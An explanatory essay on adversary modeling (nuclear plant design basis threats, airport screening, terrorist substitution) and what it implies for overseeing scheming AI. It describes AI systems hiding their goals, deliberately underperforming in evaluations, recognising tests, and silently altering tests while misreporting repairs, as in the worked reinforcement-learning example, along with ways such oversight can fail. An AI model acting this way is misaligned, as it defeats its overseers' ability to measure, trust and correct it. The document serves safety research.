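# Adversary modeling in security practice and how far it applies to scheming AI

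## What adversary modeling is and what a scheming AI is

Adversary modeling means describing an opponent's intent, capability and adaptation well enough to plan a defense. Counterterrorism agencies model armed groups, nuclear regulators model saboteurs, and cryptographers model eavesdroppers. AI companies have begun to model their own products as adversaries, because a capable AI system might come to pursue goals its makers never intended and hide this from them. But security practitioners developed most of the available methods against people, and some of these methods may depend on facts about people that aren't true of software.

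### An opponent who chooses

An adversary is an agent that chooses its actions to defeat the defender's purposes. A storm or a burst pipe can do as much damage without choosing anything. The US Department of Homeland Security makes this distinction in its official lexicon of risk terms (DHS, 2010). It classifies tornadoes under "non-adaptive risk" because their physical characteristics stay the same whatever anyone does about them. It classifies terrorism, transnational crime and insider threats under "adaptive risk" because the people behind them can change their behavior in response to protective measures.

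The difference matters even in simple arithmetic. DHS gives the example of an invented facility with a 20 percent chance of a natural disaster and a 5 percent chance of an attempted attack. An attack succeeds only if both the guards (10 percent) and the security equipment (30 percent) fail to stop it. An attempt therefore succeeds 3 percent of the time, and the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0015. If the owner buys better equipment that fails only 10 percent of the time, the calculated risk of a successful attack falls to a third of what it was.

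The calculation would be complete for a machine fault, but here the 5 percent stands for a person's decision. An attacker who notices the new equipment may give up, so that the owner gains more than the calculation shows, or may go to the unprotected building next door, so that the owner has only moved the risk. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.3 also assumes that guards and equipment fail independently. If the attacker bribes a guard who holds the alarm code, both fail together, and an attempt could succeed as much as 10 percent of the time instead of 3. DHS also notes that for risks involving human choice, the probability of an event may depend on its consequences, since an attacker may prefer the target where the damage would be greatest.

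### Intent, capability, opportunity and adaptation

A bicycle thief at a railway station illustrates intent, capability, opportunity and adaptation. Intent is what an adversary wants and whether it is ready to act on it. The thief wants bicycles to resell and is willing to steal them. Capability is what an adversary could do if it tried. The thief's bolt cutters can cut a cable lock but not a steel D-lock. Opportunity is the access and the gaps in safeguards that would let an attempt succeed, such as a rack outside the camera's view and commuters who do not look up. Adaptation is any change in an adversary's behavior that a defense causes. Once the commuters buy D-locks, the thief may come back after midnight, try the next station, save up for an angle grinder, or unbolt and remove the whole rack.

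DHS calls such reactions "threat shifting" and sorts them by whether the adversary changes the timing, target, resources or method. Changing the target or method is also called substitution. A defense can still help when this happens, because adapting often has downsides for the adversary. An angle grinder takes money, makes noise and keeps the thief in public view for longer, so the commuters gain even if he persists. People who call a defense useless usually point to substitution, as when police occupy one street corner and drug dealers move a few blocks away, but DHS points out that this complaint assumes moving has no downsides for the dealers. Adaptation can, however, leave the defender worse off by steering the adversary toward an attack that does more harm or is more likely to succeed. For example, a thief who gives up on the station might start on people's garages.

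A threat model combines these into an explicit account of who might attack, why, with what, and by which routes. The vocabulary varies between fields. Some counterterrorism analysts say "access" where others say "opportunity", and the AI evaluator METR used the terms "means, motive and opportunity" when it assessed AI agents inside four companies in 2026.

### Two traditions

Counterterrorism analysts usually start from particular groups. *Terrorism Net Assessment* (Kelly, Gompert and Sudkamp, 2023), a RAND study, assesses each group by its intent, its capabilities and its access to targets. Intent has two stages. A group first decides that it would like to attack something, then makes an operational decision to try, weighing risk and the chance of success as any organization would. Capabilities include what keeps the group in existence, such as leadership and recruitment, and what a specific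 attack requires, such as weapons, training and skill at deception. Access depends partly on whether the group believes it can get through at a reasonable risk. Air marshals can therefore protect flights they are not on, because a would-be hijacker does not know which flights those are.

The evidence for such estimates is patchy. MI5, the British domestic security service, explains on its public page *Threat Levels* how officials choose among five levels, from "low" (an attack is highly unlikely) to "critical" (an attack is highly likely in the near future). They weigh the available intelligence, the terrorists' capability and intentions, and the timescale. MI5 says that specific, reliable threat information is rare and that most judgments draw on fragments of information, previous attacks and comparison with events abroad.

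Computer security practitioners usually assume that a hostile attacker exists and specify only what the attacker knows and can reach, not the attacker's motive. The classic example is Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883, the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, as rendered in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. All the security should depend on the key, a short secret that the correspondents can remember and easily change. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

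Kerckhoffs required designers to plan as though the enemy already had the design, but he did not require them to publish it. An army that sends the same cipher to hundreds of telegraph offices will sooner or later lose a copy to capture or desertion. If the cipher's security depends only on the key, the army can change the key that evening instead of replacing the whole design. Petitcolas draws the general lesson that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a designer should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

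A defense that holds under these assumptions works against any attacker who stays within the stated limits, whether a bored student or a foreign intelligence service, so the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants. Counterterrorism can rarely work this way. Kelly and colleagues describe an attacker who needs only one undefended target out of an almost infinite number, while the defender needs to succeed everywhere, all the time. The defender has no equivalent of a short key that would protect every railway station, and so has to ration guards and money. Doing that sensibly requires some idea of who is likely to attack what.

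The traditions overlap. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, has a method called Cyber Prep that rates cyber adversaries by capability, intent and targeting. It deliberately considers the attacker's goals as well as the usual resources and skills. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes both approaches in a single glossary entry for *adversary*. One definition, taken from the Department of Homeland Security, is based on harmful activity or the intent to conduct it. The other covers any entity that lacks authorization to access or modify information, or that "works to defeat any protections", without mentioning motive.

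### Misaligned AI and scheming

A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behavior differ from what its developers or users intended. Developers and users may intend different things, as Pistillo and Stix (2025) point out in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, written for Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for scheming. For example, a model that faithfully follows its developer's privacy rules could obstruct an intelligence agency that bought it to gather intelligence.

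Misalignment can arise by accident. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish two ways this happens. In reward hacking, the system exploits a gap between the developers' scoring rule and what they wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the scoring rule may be correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same score in training. For example, a program trained on mazes whose exit is always in the top right corner may still head for that corner when the exit is elsewhere. People can also plant misalignment on purpose, for instance by poisoning a model so that a trigger sets off the unwanted behavior.

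A scheming AI is a misaligned AI that strategically pursues its own goals while hiding them from the people overseeing it. Pistillo and Stix regard concealment as a convergent strategy, one that helps with nearly any misaligned goal, because overseers who discovered the goal would try to stop the system from pursuing it. Uuk and colleagues distinguish two ways a scheming model could mislead its testers. It may look better behaved than it is when they examine its propensities (deceptive alignment), or less able than it is when they measure its skills (sandbagging). This is a problem for adversary modeling because analysts try to estimate both intent and capability, and a scheming AI has a reason to misrepresent both. It also works with access that people have granted it, so it resembles an insider, such as the FBI agent and spy Robert Hanssen, more than an outsider who breaks in.

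DHS defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". For an AI system, it is enough to define intent as a disposition to act toward some outcome, whether or not the system has anything like desire.

Scheming is easy to confuse with other problems. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to tidy a customer database, and the next morning the backup is gone. If the agent misread a date format and took the backup for an expired file, it made an honest error. If the disk was full and the agent cleared space using an administrator's password it found in a settings file, it was overeager, because it exceeded its authority to complete the task the company had set. If an employee told the agent to delete the backup to cover up a fraud, that is misuse, and the employee is the adversary. The agent was scheming only if it deleted the backup for a purpose of its own and hid what it was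 doing. For example, it might have deleted the backup because it recorded that the agent had been copying files to an unapproved server, and then reported a disk fault.

The damage is the same in all four cases, but they differ in whose goal the deletion served and whether the agent concealed it. An investigator may have trouble establishing either. Some cases could fall in between, such as an overeager agent that leaves the borrowed password out of its report. Pistillo and Stix list reward hacking among the scheming strategies that evaluators should test for, while Uuk and colleagues treat it as a separate property. Under the definition used here, reward hacking counts as scheming only when the system strategically hides it.

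Pistillo and Stix cited scheming in controlled tests that gave the model a misaligned goal, and preliminary evidence of it in tests that did not. In a 2026 review of 19 studies, Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies did well on external validity, the degree to which a finding carries over to real use, so they contain no solid demonstration of scheming outside staged conditions. They also cover only models available up to mid-2025, which much more capable ones have since replaced.

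An AI company could follow either security tradition. It could assume that its model is hostile and consider only what information the model has and what it can access. The company then wouldn't have to determine whether the model is misaligned. But it built the model to do useful work, which requires access. Uuk and colleagues also note a dispute over whether safeguards can ever be enough for a highly capable system that is not aligned. Alternatively, the company could estimate the model's intent, using evidence that the model may have influenced.

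### Five questions for any method

Methods for modeling adversaries rely on assumptions about the opponent. Their designers often had no reason to state these assumptions because they were true of the people the designers had in mind. Five questions help identify the assumptions most likely to fail when the opponent is a scheming AI.

1. Are the adversary's goals stable enough to predict from? Even for terrorist groups, Kelly and colleagues warn, intent is not a constant, and a group that poses a threat today might not tomorrow. Such groups do at least have leaders, manifestos and a history. An AI model's goals might change with a further round of training, or with the wording of its instructions; in some of the tests that Pistillo and Stix cite, the misaligned goal came from the material the researchers had put in front of the model.

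2. What does it know of the defense? Kerckhoffs's answer was to assume that it knows everything except the key. An AI system may have met published descriptions of its overseers' methods in its training data. It may also show evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is, or may be, in a test, and a system that can tell a test from real work can behave well in the test. It is not obvious what would play the part of the key here, a small secret that the defender can keep and easily replace.

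3. Does getting caught cost it anything? DHS describes two sorts of deterrent: the prospect of punishment, and measures such as fences and checkpoints that lower the adversary's confidence of success. Prison is no threat to a program. Retraining or shutdown might be, but only for a system with goals that reach beyond the task in hand. A system without such goals could fail, and try again, at no cost to itself.

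4. Do adversaries act independently of one another? Two burglars in the same town have different skills and different nerves, and a lock that defeats one may not defeat the other. A company may run thousands of copies of a single AI model, all with the same flaws and probably the same dispositions. That makes one copy unusually informative about the rest. It also means that many copies could go wrong at the same moment, and that a copy set to check another's work might fail along with it, like the guard and the alarm in the bribery case.

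5. Is there a record of real attacks to learn from? Past frequencies, DHS notes, generally cannot give a precise estimate for something as rare as a catastrophic terrorist attack. Analysts fall back on subjective probability, a stated degree of belief, which should approach the observed frequency as data accumulate. For scheming AI the studies come mostly from artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues add that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents after deployment, or to trace them to their cause, so a short list of known incidents is weak evidence that there have been few.

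## How nuclear plant security specifies the attacker's capability

The owner of a nuclear power plant usually can't know who, if anyone, is planning to attack it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, therefore specifies an attacker, called the design basis threat, that a facility must be able to defeat. Owners arrange their barriers, alarms and guards to stop that attacker. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NRC and intelligence officials knew of no specific plan to attack a plant, though plants still had to prepare for an attack.

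The NRC therefore assumes the attackers' intent, sets their capability itself, and requires the plant's guards to keep them from destroying or disabling vital equipment. The commissioners who head the agency agreed in 2003 that private guards need not "defeat" an attack outright, because that might require offensive tactics that the law denies them.

### The attacker on paper

Section 73.1 of Title 10 of the federal regulations publicly describes the attacker. eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, the government's online text as of July 2026, sets out two design basis threats, one for sabotage that releases radiation and one for the theft of material usable in a bomb. Power reactors must guard against the first, in which the attackers have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to hit. They carry explosives, incapacitating agents, and automatic weapons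 with silencers and long-range accuracy, and may arrive by land or water. An insider may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms, opening doors and joining in the violence. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs, an internal threat and a cyber attack.

The regulation doesn't specify the number of attackers. It requires plants to handle attackers who enter as one group at one point, as several groups at several points, or individually. The NRC keeps the number, the exact weapons and the size of the bombs in documents that only cleared people with a need to know may read, presumably because attackers who knew the number could bring more people than the plant was prepared for.

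The NRC keeps the assumed number of attackers secret but has described how it chose it. In NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that accompanied the current rule, the agency said its analysts had examined group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including a few very large ones. GAO learned that the chosen number falls within the range of most known terrorist cells. The analysts had considered a larger number but rejected it because a larger cell would be more likely to be detected before it could strike. Some members of the public wanted the rule to assume at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The NRC replied that an official US report had counted four separate hijackings that day, though it admitted that the FBI had counted a single act by four coordinated teams.

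After the September 11 attacks, the NRC required plants to prepare for a considerably more capable attacker. It had issued its first design basis threat in the late 1970s and added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. In April 2003 it ordered plants to prepare for more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a bigger vehicle bomb. The 2007 rule put the general features of the threat into the public regulation and added waterborne bombs, cyber attacks, attacks by multiple groups and the possibility of more than one insider.

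The NRC continued to leave attack from the air out of the specification, although about 820 of the 919 public comments asked for shields of steel beams and cables, or similar barriers, around the plants. The NRC answered that shooting down aircraft takes military weapons, which private guards can't have, and that plants had already received orders to prepare for the fires and explosions a crash might cause. It also argued more generally that the specification needs a limit, because someone can always imagine a worse attack. The NRC sets that limit at the largest attacker that it believes a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against.

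### Who decides what the attacker carries

That stopping point combines what terrorists can do with what guards can handle, and GAO's main criticism in 2006 was that the NRC had failed to keep them separate. The agency's threat analysts sent out a draft in January 2003 and took comments from the industry while still analyzing the intelligence. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the violent insider. It argued that some sites did not have enough land to keep so large a bomb at a safe distance. It also said that one weapon would make the plants' ballistic shielding obsolete and that another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against.

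The analysts reduced the attacker's assumed bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed several weapons from the specification. The commissioners then voted to remove two more, one of which had been common in terrorist arsenals since the 1970s, according to the NRC's analysis. The violent insider stayed in the specification, but the commissioners added that plants could make one less likely through a "human reliability program" of background checks, drug tests, psychological evaluations and yearly reviews by supervisors.

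GAO found that the process made it look as if the industry had dictated the changes, but it did not establish that this had happened. The appearance arose because the analysts had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. The Department of Energy's own design basis threat for comparable sites adds to that appearance, because the department used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist cells but specified an attacker with weapons that the NRC's attacker did not have.

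NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defenses were reasonable. They had deliberately combined the analysis with the consultation to save time after September 11, and had since gone back to doing one after the other. They resisted GAO's request for explicit criteria on what private guards can handle, arguing that criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion. In 2007 the agency added that it may not legally consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and that it had not considered it when writing the rule. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding that commissioners weighed cost, among other factors, in their 2003 votes.

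GAO later marked its recommendations as implemented. A different branch of the NRC now evaluates the industry's comments first, which answers the complaint about the analysts. On the criteria, GAO cited the 2007 rule, but the NRC had called detailed criteria "unduly restrictive" in the notice for that rule.

Some limit on the specified attack is defensible if the government covers larger ones, and the NRC does plan for those with police, the military and other agencies. But plants are designed around the specification, and GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself depends on how closely a real attack resembles the specified one.

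### Mock attacks

The NRC tests a plant's defense with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary team tries to reach and "destroy" a target set. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. Federal law requires these exercises at least every three years.

NRC staff described the routine in a 2026 background paper. Inspectors first spend a week at the plant touring the site, studying its defensive strategy and playing out attacks on a tabletop. They design scenarios around the weaknesses they find, with advice from US special operations forces. The mock attackers then have about two weeks to plan and rehearse. During the exercise, one shift of guards keeps protecting the plant while another fights the attackers with laser equipment and blank ammunition.

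The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* says that in 2025 the agency ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections, 17 of them at power plants and one at a fuel facility. It canceled three more exercises because of weather or a lapse in government funding. The NRC rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal, meaning the guards saved only part of the target set, and two ineffective, meaning the attackers took out all of it. There were eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, never more than two in a year. The NRC classed every one as a finding of "very low" security significance, even though the attackers had taken out the whole target set.

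A success rate of 30 in 33 doesn't measure the chance of surviving a real attack. The mock team can use only what the design basis threat allows, and the guards know roughly when to expect it. GAO staff watched three inspections in the mid-2000s and saw a plant employee make gestures that may have given away the evening's targets. They also noted that an exercise ends once the guards stop the attack, so a strong outer defense can leave the inner one untested. But the mock attackers also get a week of inside research and expert help, which real terrorists might not. The exercises are probably most useful for exposing faults. NRC staff wrote in 2026 that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a written security plan.

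The program is now changing. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which he blamed for a "win or lose" mindset, and letting plants write the detailed scenarios, subject to NRC approval. He also told the commissioners that his staff planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that would cap how many features of the design basis threat one exercise can combine. He acknowledged that people might see a test as less independent if the plant helps design it.

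In April 2026, the commissioners approved a larger role for plants and told staff to describe outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. They also decided that, after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will stop running the exercises and instead observe a single one that the plant conducts (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety expert at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. The new arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because a plant that designs and runs its own test has a reason to make it easy.

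### Attacker classes for AI companies

Security researchers have used much the same method to protect AI companies from human thieves. In a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues considered how a company could protect its model weights. These are the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, so someone who copies them has in effect copied the model.

The report grades attackers by "operational capacity", from opportunistic criminals after money to nation-states with vast resources. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 attack vectors in it. The report estimates how feasible each vector is for each category of attacker. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and recommends benchmarks for each.

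A later report, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapts the scheme to research ideas, which are harder to protect because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. It matches five security levels to five levels of attacker and describes the level a company will probably need if it wants to stop a given attacker. The company, or a government, still has to choose which attacker to stop. The NRC makes that choice for the plants it regulates, and the 2003 dispute shows how important the choice is.

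### Specifying an AI as the attacker

An AI company could write a design basis threat for its own model. It would assume that the model wants to cause harm, state what the model can do, and test whether the safeguards hold. The assumption about intent carries over well, since the method doesn't require the attacker's goals to be stable or even known. The method also doesn't rely on deterrence, because the attackers specified for nuclear plants are already assumed to be willing to die.

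A scheming AI's capability is harder to specify. The NRC took its numbers from a long record of attacks by people, and no comparable record exists for AI systems. Its analysts also kept the number of attackers down because a large group of people is hard to hide, whereas nobody has to recruit a model's thousands of copies or smuggle them into the country. The measures that make a violent insider less likely, such as drug tests and psychological evaluations, have no obvious equivalent for software. A scheming AI would have reason to fake its answers in a psychological evaluation.

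Secrecy is also less reliable against a scheming AI. The NRC can keep the details of its specified attacker locked away, but an AI system working inside the company may find the company's description of what its safeguards can stop. Those limits take much longer to change than a cryptographic key of the kind Kerckhoffs described.

An AI company has an advantage over a nuclear plant because it can test the adversary directly, by giving its model a task and recording the score. The NRC has to infer what terrorists could do from attacks elsewhere. But the model's score may soon be out of date, and the model may have deliberately underperformed.

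The NRC's method suits an attacker whose abilities are bounded and change slowly. After September 2001 the agency took 19 months to revise the specification, and plants had another 18 months to put the new defenses in place. The first full round of exercises was due to finish in 2007. Truck bombs and rifles did not change much in that time, but AI models change much faster. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

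Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this gain equals roughly four months' progress at the earlier rate. The index doesn't measure skill at getting past safeguards, which could grow faster or slower than general ability. Still, a specification that took three years to write and implement would describe a model the company had long since replaced. An AI version would need an expiry date, a new measurement for every new model, and some margin for abilities the model might gain between measurements.

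The other problem is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, some of which hid part of their ability under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. However, training the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored their full performance. The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

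Those false alarms are a serious flaw for someone trying to catch a schemer. They matter much less for a design basis threat, which requires the highest score the model can reach, regardless of why it scored lower before. However, people built these sandbaggers, and a model that came to sandbag by itself might respond differently to the training. The testers also needed a correct demonstration, which they may not have for a task they can't do themselves.

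People in nuclear security already worry that mock attackers won't try. Industry groups manage the teams that stage mock attacks on US plants, so NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise the teams and watch for conflicts of interest. A scheming model has a stronger motive to lose than these teams do when a company asks it to attack the company's safeguards. A safer test would also use human attackers and models the company has trained to try hard, and would give them at least the capability stated in the specification.

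With those changes, a company can still assume hostile intent and test its defense against a stated capability. It would do well to follow the reform GAO asked for by separating the people who estimate the model's abilities from those who would pay for stronger safeguards. It would also have to decide who handles an attacker that exceeds the specification. A nuclear plant can call on the police and the armed forces, but it is not clear whom an AI company would call.

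## How terrorists adapted to airport metal detectors

Unlike the mock attackers who test a nuclear plant, real attackers can choose another target or method. Airport security is a well-studied example. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Hijackings became much rarer, but kidnappings and assassinations became more common.

### Fewer hijackings, more kidnappings

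In 1978 the economist William Landes found that far fewer American planes were hijacked after airports installed metal detectors. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler then studied what terrorists had done instead. Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that they expected terrorist groups to economize on scarce resources much as firms do. A group that finds hijacking harder may switch to a similar kind of attack, just as a manufacturer may switch to aluminum when steel gets expensive.

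To test this, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They treated each type of attack as a separate series and applied vector autoregression, which forecasts each series from the recent past of all of them. The forecast for kidnappings, for instance, uses earlier hijackings and assassinations as well as earlier kidnappings. They added intervention analysis, in which a variable switches from 0 to 1 when a policy begins. If kidnappings then exceed the forecast by more than chance can explain, they attribute the difference to the policy.

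Enders and Sandler evaluated six policies, including airport metal detectors. The detectors reduced hijackings and diplomatic incidents, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a place and hold the people inside, all increased. Economists would call hijacking and kidnapping substitutes, because making one harder increased the other. Types of attack that rise or fall together are complements. Enders and Sandler found strong evidence of both relationships. Evaluating a defense therefore requires also counting the types of attack it wasn't aimed at.

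Substitution matters most when the new attack is deadlier than the old one. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that terrorists who attacked people instead of facilities may have caused fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people.

The study can't show that any particular group gave up hijacking for kidnapping. It used totals for many groups, so the new kidnappers may have been different people with different grievances. It also can't fully separate the effect of the detectors from the effects of other changes at about the same time. If some governments that had sheltered hijackers had begun sending them home in early 1973, hijackings would have fallen in the same quarters, and the analysis would have attributed the drop to the detectors. The rise in assassinations is even harder to attribute to airport security, since assassinations can increase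 for many other reasons.

Other evaluations support the fall in hijackings more firmly than the shift to other attacks. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared the detectors with stronger embassy security, tougher US terrorism laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya, and found the detectors the most successful of the four. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention practices, calls airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada also concluded that detectors reduce hijackings, but said only that terrorists "may" switch to other attacks, such as assassinations. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism strategy. With so few studies available, these assessments probably share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

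Substitution also depends on the kind of measure. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), an overview from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones, which aim to capture or kill terrorists or destroy a group's assets. A metal detector makes one kind of attack harder but leaves the group with the same money and people for other kinds, whereas destroying its assets leaves it with less for any attack. Governments can also make nonviolent action easier, which gives the group an alternative to violence.

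### Other ways to respond

Changing the target or method is only one way to respond to a new defense. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger et al., 2018) lists several others. At an airport, for example, a group could hide from the detector by carrying a weapon that contains no metal, or avoid it by entering through an unscreened staff door while still targeting the same flight. It could attack the defense directly by shooting the screeners, or absorb losses by sending five teams in the hope that one gets through. It could also reorganize to compensate, perhaps by recruiting a baggage handler.

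These responses change the risk in different ways, either directly or through what the group gives up to make them. Sending five teams lets the group keep its original plan, but it may lose four of them. Recruiting a baggage handler could take a year in which the group does little else. A defender who can predict the response can therefore better estimate how much a defense reduces the risk.

Jackson and colleagues illustrated how to make such predictions with two sets of evidence about jihadist groups. The first was open historical records of how al-Qa'ida and its associates had responded to defenses, which they called the groups' "expressed adaptation preferences". The second, which may hint at what the groups would do next, was posts from jihadist internet boards and a small number of seized documents that governments had released. They coded the posts and documents for what attackers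 seemed to prefer and what drove their decisions.

The historical record and the online posts both have gaps. A group that successfully hid from a defense may have left no trace in the public record, so the history probably understates how often groups hid. The posts were a convenience sample, made up of what the researchers could get, and someone who argues about tactics online may never plan an attack.

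Terrorists also have good reasons not to adapt much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes most terrorist groups as conservative in their methods. If a newly designed bomb fails to explode, the group has wasted scarce money and time, and testing it beforehand gives the police more chances to notice. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Even the September 11 attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

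Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin similarly argue in the journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that terrorists favor technology that is cheap, accessible and reliable. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican armed group, set off many of its bombs with the Memopark, a Swiss mechanical timer designed to remind motorists that their parking was about to expire. Al-Qa'ida instead invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but it has yet to show a serious operational capability with any of them.

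This conservatism makes substitution easier to predict. The attacks that increased after 1973 were all familiar, so a defender could have listed them in advance, though perhaps not predicted which would increase most. But Enders and Sandler's method needs past data on each type of attack, so it would have missed a completely new one.

### Adaptation through training

Terrorists adapt to a metal detector by noticing it and planning around it. An AI model might do the same, but training can also adapt the model's behavior to a defense without anyone, including the model, planning it. This can happen in reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an automatic update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader penalizes only the misbehavior it detects, the updates can reinforce the misbehavior it misses.

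*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes cognitive patterns as computations inside a model that influence what it does. Selection can make these patterns more or less influential, much as it can make long beaks more common in a population of birds without any bird wanting one.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for this process. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments they have mostly made in words. The aim is to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

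An equation from a separate paper shows how this kind of selection works. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for language models and found that it was the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that an observer can identify from the model's output alone, it is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

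Here ΔT is the change in the average level of the trait after one update, and s is how strongly a response shows the trait. The weight ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Cov is covariance, which is positive when the update tends to make responses that show the trait more likely. The full equation has a second term for traits that researchers measure inside the model, because an update can change how the model represents them.

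Suppose a company trains a model to repair broken programs, and the model makes 100 attempts. In 80 of them it tries to make a proper repair, and half of these succeed. In the other 20 it cheats by altering the test that the program failed. Its reports disclose the cheating in 10 of these attempts, and the grader gives them no credit. The reports omit it in the other 10, and the grader credits them as real repairs. In total, 50 attempts get credit, 40 honest and 10 dishonest, and 50 do not. Suppose the training update then makes every credited attempt 1.2 times as likely and every other attempt 0.8 times as likely.

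Silent cheating then rises from 10 percent of attempts to 12 percent. The equation gives the same answer. The average of ω times s is 0.1 × 1.2, or 0.12, and subtracting the product of their separate averages, 1 × 0.1, leaves an increase of 0.02. Admitted cheating falls from 10 percent to 8, and successful honest repairs rise from 40 percent to 48. These rates can change even if the model doesn't know that the grader exists. The model cheats exactly as often as before, but the company sees fewer confessions and more successful honest repairs, so it could easily conclude that the training had made the model more honest.

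A trait can also spread without helping to earn the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and they looked for it by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, supposedly from another person, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions are usually right, following them tends to coincide with reward. They varied the accuracy of the suggestions from 10 to 90 percent and measured how far wrong suggestions swayed the model. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

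This kind of selection can only work on what a model already does at least occasionally. In a simpler simulation, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait could not spread if no available response displayed it, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict how much each behavior will spread, based on how common it was before reinforcement learning and how much better than average it scored. In the report's formula, the gain is proportional to the product of the two, so a behavior found in 1 percent of attempts initially gains a tenth as much weight as an equally advantageous one found in 10 percent. The report compares predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs and finds that the formula predicted later behavior better than the starting frequency alone. A company could use such estimates as a warning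 before training starts.

One trait that might spread this way is the habit of working out what the grader wants. *Physics of RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explores this with a toy model in which each attempt either uses this reward-seeking reasoning or doesn't. Tactics an AI learns at chess won't help it write essays, but asking what the grader wants may help with both, so success at chess can strengthen the habit in essay writing too. In the toy model, reward-seeking becomes more likely to win out as the variety of tasks grows. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more variety it needs to win out.

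The essay acknowledges that several assumptions are unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into one of two kinds. It proposes testing the model's predictions in small experiments with language models before relying on its details.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results could be right, since the models and their training differed, but they suggest that reinforcement learning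 doesn't always produce a reward-seeker that this test can detect.

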